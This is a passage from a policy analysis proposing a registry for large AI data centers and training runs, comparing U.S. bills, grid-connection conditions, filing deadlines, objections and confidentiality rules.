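- Representative Eugene Vindman would have EIA publish information about existing and proposed data centers, including who owns them. Companies could pay up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports, as Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, explains.
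- Senator Dick Durbin's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), covers anyone "seeking to construct" a data center of 25 MW or more. They would report projected energy and water use for its first five years.
- Warner's bill also starts at 25 MW and requires a first disclosure at least 180 days before a site opens.

Durbin's bill would give the earliest warning of a planned site if officials enforced it well, but it sets no deadline for reporting one. Its federal fine of $20,000 a day applies to a "data center operator", and a company that has only applied to build a data center could say it isn't one. Neither Durbin's text nor Warner's includes questions about chips, tenants or training. Durbin's would let states add questions to the annual reports on running sites, so a state could ask about training, but only after a site is running.

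King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes a separate bill in which Warner has proposed a public registry of frontier models. Developers would have to register a model and give the National Security Agency access to it before release. Neither bill connects a model to the site where it was trained. Adding a line for the training location to the model registration form would make that connection, but only after training was over.

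A registry that covers tenants, chips and training runs would need an act of Congress to last. A president could again order reporting under the Defense Production Act, but the next president could cancel the order. EPA has a narrower power to demand information under section 114 of the Clean Air Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* reports that eight members of Congress urged the agency in 2023 to use this power on cryptocurrency mines. EPA might use it to ask about the campus's turbines, but it would struggle to justify questions about training runs as relevant to air pollution.

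### No registration, no connection

The fourth design adds a penalty that developers would take seriously. When a developer registers, the authority's website immediately issues a numbered receipt. The utility won't begin its study without that number, and it asks for a current receipt before first power and before each later increase in load. The utility doesn't read or judge the registration.

No published proposal would attach a notice about AI training to the power process. Texas's 2026 audit comes closest in practice, because it made grid connection depend on answers. The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go much further. It would keep data centers off the grid unless they had a "Zero Rate Effect Certificate", which concerns other customers' bills rather than AI. Representative Chip Roy's bill is milder. According to Texas Scorecard's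 *Rep. Roy Files Legislation To Track Data Center Water and Energy Use*, it would track energy and water use at large data centers that receive federal support or faster permits.

A state legislature could impose the condition on retail service within its borders. FERC probably could not do it alone, since in October 2026 it rejected PJM rules that it thought placed obligations directly on retail customers. Congress could pass a national rule, or use the gentler method of the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which requires states to consider certain utility standards but lets them decline to adopt them. Vindman wants to use that law to make states consider limits on rate increases, according to News From The States' *Va. congressmen file energy cost transparency, data center attack protections bills*. Congress could add a registration standard in the same way, though some states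 would decline to adopt it.

A condition on the grid connection alone would not cover the turbines. With 300 MW of its own power, the campus could run about 120,000 Rubin chips and pass 10^26 operations in six days without waiting for the utility. The air permit would therefore need the same condition.

### What each office would learn, and when

The table applies existing procedures, and then the second and third designs, to the campus. The utility row assumes today's forms, without the extra questions, and the forwarding row assumes that developers must also tell the utility when they sign a tenant. "Too late" means after the training run has begun.

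| Office | Land | Power | Owner | Tenant | Chips | Training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility and grid operator | Mar 2027 | Mar 2027, 900 MW | Mar 2027, subsidiary | Perhaps never | Never | Never |
| County | Sep 2027 | Sep 2027, roughly | Sep 2027, subsidiary | Perhaps never | Never | Never |
| Air regulator | Jan 2028 | Jan 2028, 300 MW | Jan 2028, subsidiary | Perhaps never | Never | Never |
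| State AI office, under a law like California's | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never | Jan 2031, too late |
| AI authority, with forwarding | Apr 2027 | Apr 2027, 900 MW | Apr 2027, subsidiary | Apr 2029 | Never | Never |
| AI authority, with a registry | Apr 2027 | Apr 2027, 1,200 MW | Apr 2027, parent company | Apr 2029 | Jul 2029 | Jan 2030 |

Unlike forwarding, registration reveals the parent company and the full 1,200 MW, but its main advantage is in the last two columns, which depend on a duty on the tenant. It gives no earlier warning of the land or the tenant. For two years the authority would know about the campus but not who will use it, and no form can identify the tenant in that period because the developer doesn't know either.

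The registry row also depends on everyone filing honestly. If the developer didn't file, the utility's list would still reveal the campus in 2027, but no power record would reveal a planned training run beforehand if the tenant didn't report it.

### Objections

**Utilities know nothing about AI**, so they should not decide whether a site is dangerous. In all four designs, the utility handles megawatts, dates and receipt numbers, and leaves questions about models to someone else. The AI authority does need staff who understand the answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the United States, the EU nor Britain has an independent technical way to verify the computing figures that developers report, so hiring experts would not be enough to catch a developer who lies carefully.

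**It will cause delay.** The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that connecting a site can already take years and that the United States risks losing its lead in AI. It cites projections that keeping most AI data centers in the country may require over 100 GW of additional power by 2030. The paperwork itself would add little to the cost of a site. At Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost $36 billion, while 500 hours of staff time a year at $200 an hour would cost $100,000. Waiting would cost much more, but the first three designs involve no waiting, and the fourth involves almost none if the receipt is automatic. The objection would be strong if an official had to review each registration first.

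**Washington and the states will fight over who has authority, as they already do over large grid connections.** *Big tech, states and utilities weigh in on DOE data center plan* (Camacho, 2025) reported that more than 160 parties commented on the Energy Department's proposal that FERC take charge of those connections. A registry avoids most of the dispute because it puts the duty to report on the developer and tenant and leaves retail service alone. The Durbin and Warner bills both let states collect the reports, with the federal government as a fallback. But sharing the work can make it unclear who enforces the rules. King & Spalding points out that Warner's bill names no federal regulator to collect penalties in states that choose not to take part.

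**A central list is a target for attackers.** Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia has proposed a measure to protect data centers from foreign attack, so people outside the industry share this worry. Listing the location of a 1.2 GW campus adds little danger, since the county will advertise it and satellites will photograph it. A record of where a company keeps its newest model and when it will train the next one is more sensitive. The authority can reduce the risk by not collecting information it doesn't need, such as floor plans and network security details, but it can't eliminate it.

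The most serious objection to the fourth design is that officials will use the gate for something else. The Texas audit covered noise, traffic and tax breaks as well as power, and a governor who wanted to punish a company could use a missing receipt against it. A statute could require the website to issue a receipt for any complete form, give developers a quick appeal, and forbid agencies from using the answers for taxes or rates. That last rule would also help keep the answers accurate. Warner's bill would deny a tax break to many data centers if at least 20 percent of the facility is used for AI, but does not specify how to calculate the share. A developer facing that rule has a reason to report 19 percent, and might give the AI authority the same figure. Still, a later legislature could rewrite all these protections, and having the gate in place would make misuse easier.

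**Developers might go abroad or split their sites.** Few companies would move a $36 billion campus to avoid filing a form, though some might if they expected a ban to follow. A duty on the AI company, unlike one on an American utility, can also cover the company's overseas sites, as Commerce's 2024 proposal would have done.

Splitting a training run across several sites is harder to deal with. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because several data centers may soon be able to work as one and few companies make the chips. They give 5,000 chips as an example of a modest facility that could join a large distributed run. With Rubin chips, that is about 12.5 MW, below most grid thresholds in American rules and proposals. But they expect large runs to stay in a few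 big data centers as long as nobody restricts them. Unlike a ban, a rule that only requires notice gives developers little reason to accept the inefficiency of splitting.

Good definitions can deal with the simpler ways of avoiding the rules. FERC (2026) suggests treating a site as one large load even if it has several connection points, and a bill in the U.S. Congress would add together the demand of several buildings. For sites in different states, the tenant would have to report which ones it plans to use for the same training run.

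### When to file and when to update

An early deadline leaves time to ask questions before the money is spent, but it also brings in many projects that will never be built. Under Warner's 180-day rule, the campus's first report would come in July 2029, 28 months after its power request and about a year after construction began. The schedule below gains those 28 months but covers more projects that are never built. Its figures are suggestions, and others could be reasonable.

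| Event | Who reports | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application for grid power or an air permit | Developer | 30 days after |
| New owner, tenant or subtenant | Owner and tenant | 30 days after signing |
| Order for chips that would raise the site's computing capacity by 25 percent or more | Tenant | 30 days after ordering |
| Increase of 50 MW or more in planned power, from any source | Developer | 30 days after the decision |
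| Training run above the legal threshold | Tenant | Six months before, or within two weeks of a later decision |
| Sale, cancellation or withdrawal | Developer | 30 days after |
| No change | Owner and tenant | Once a year |

The annual confirmation would let the authority remove abandoned projects. If nobody confirmed a site, the authority could mark it as doubtful, then check with the utility before deleting its entry.

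Replacing chips needs its own trigger because moving from H100 chips to Rubin chips would multiply a site's 16-bit computing capacity by about 2.8 on the same power. A trigger based on the number of chips would fail too, since each newer chip uses more power and a site might therefore have fewer of them. The 25 percent figure is meant to exclude routine repairs but include real upgrades.

The start of a training run is the hardest event to put a date on, because developers change their plans. A tenant that already has the chips could decide on Monday to start on Friday. Under the two-week rule borrowed from the EU's AI Act, the notice would then arrive after the run had started. Requiring a company to wait before starting would give the authority more time, but it would make the notice more like a permit.

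### Who sees what

The tenant would file details of its chips and training plans directly with the authority, so neither the landlord nor the utility would see them. The utility would get a receipt number, and the landlord would know that its tenant had registered.

The bills differ on how much the federal government and the public should see. Under Durbin's bill, states would send Washington only anonymized totals, which a federal AI authority could not use to find a particular campus. Warner's would publish a separate report for each site. Maksimov would let EIA collect details from each site but have it anonymize and combine them before release.

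The authority could publish the campus's location, total power and registered owner as soon as the county advertised the hearing in September 2027. Most of that would be public anyway, and neighbors or rival developers could then point out sites missing from the list. The tenant's name could stay confidential until the tenant announced it or the campus opened, and the authority could release chip figures only as national totals. Training plans would stay secret. The Freedom of Information Act already protects trade secrets, but a clause in the new statute exempting these fields by name would leave less to argue about in court.
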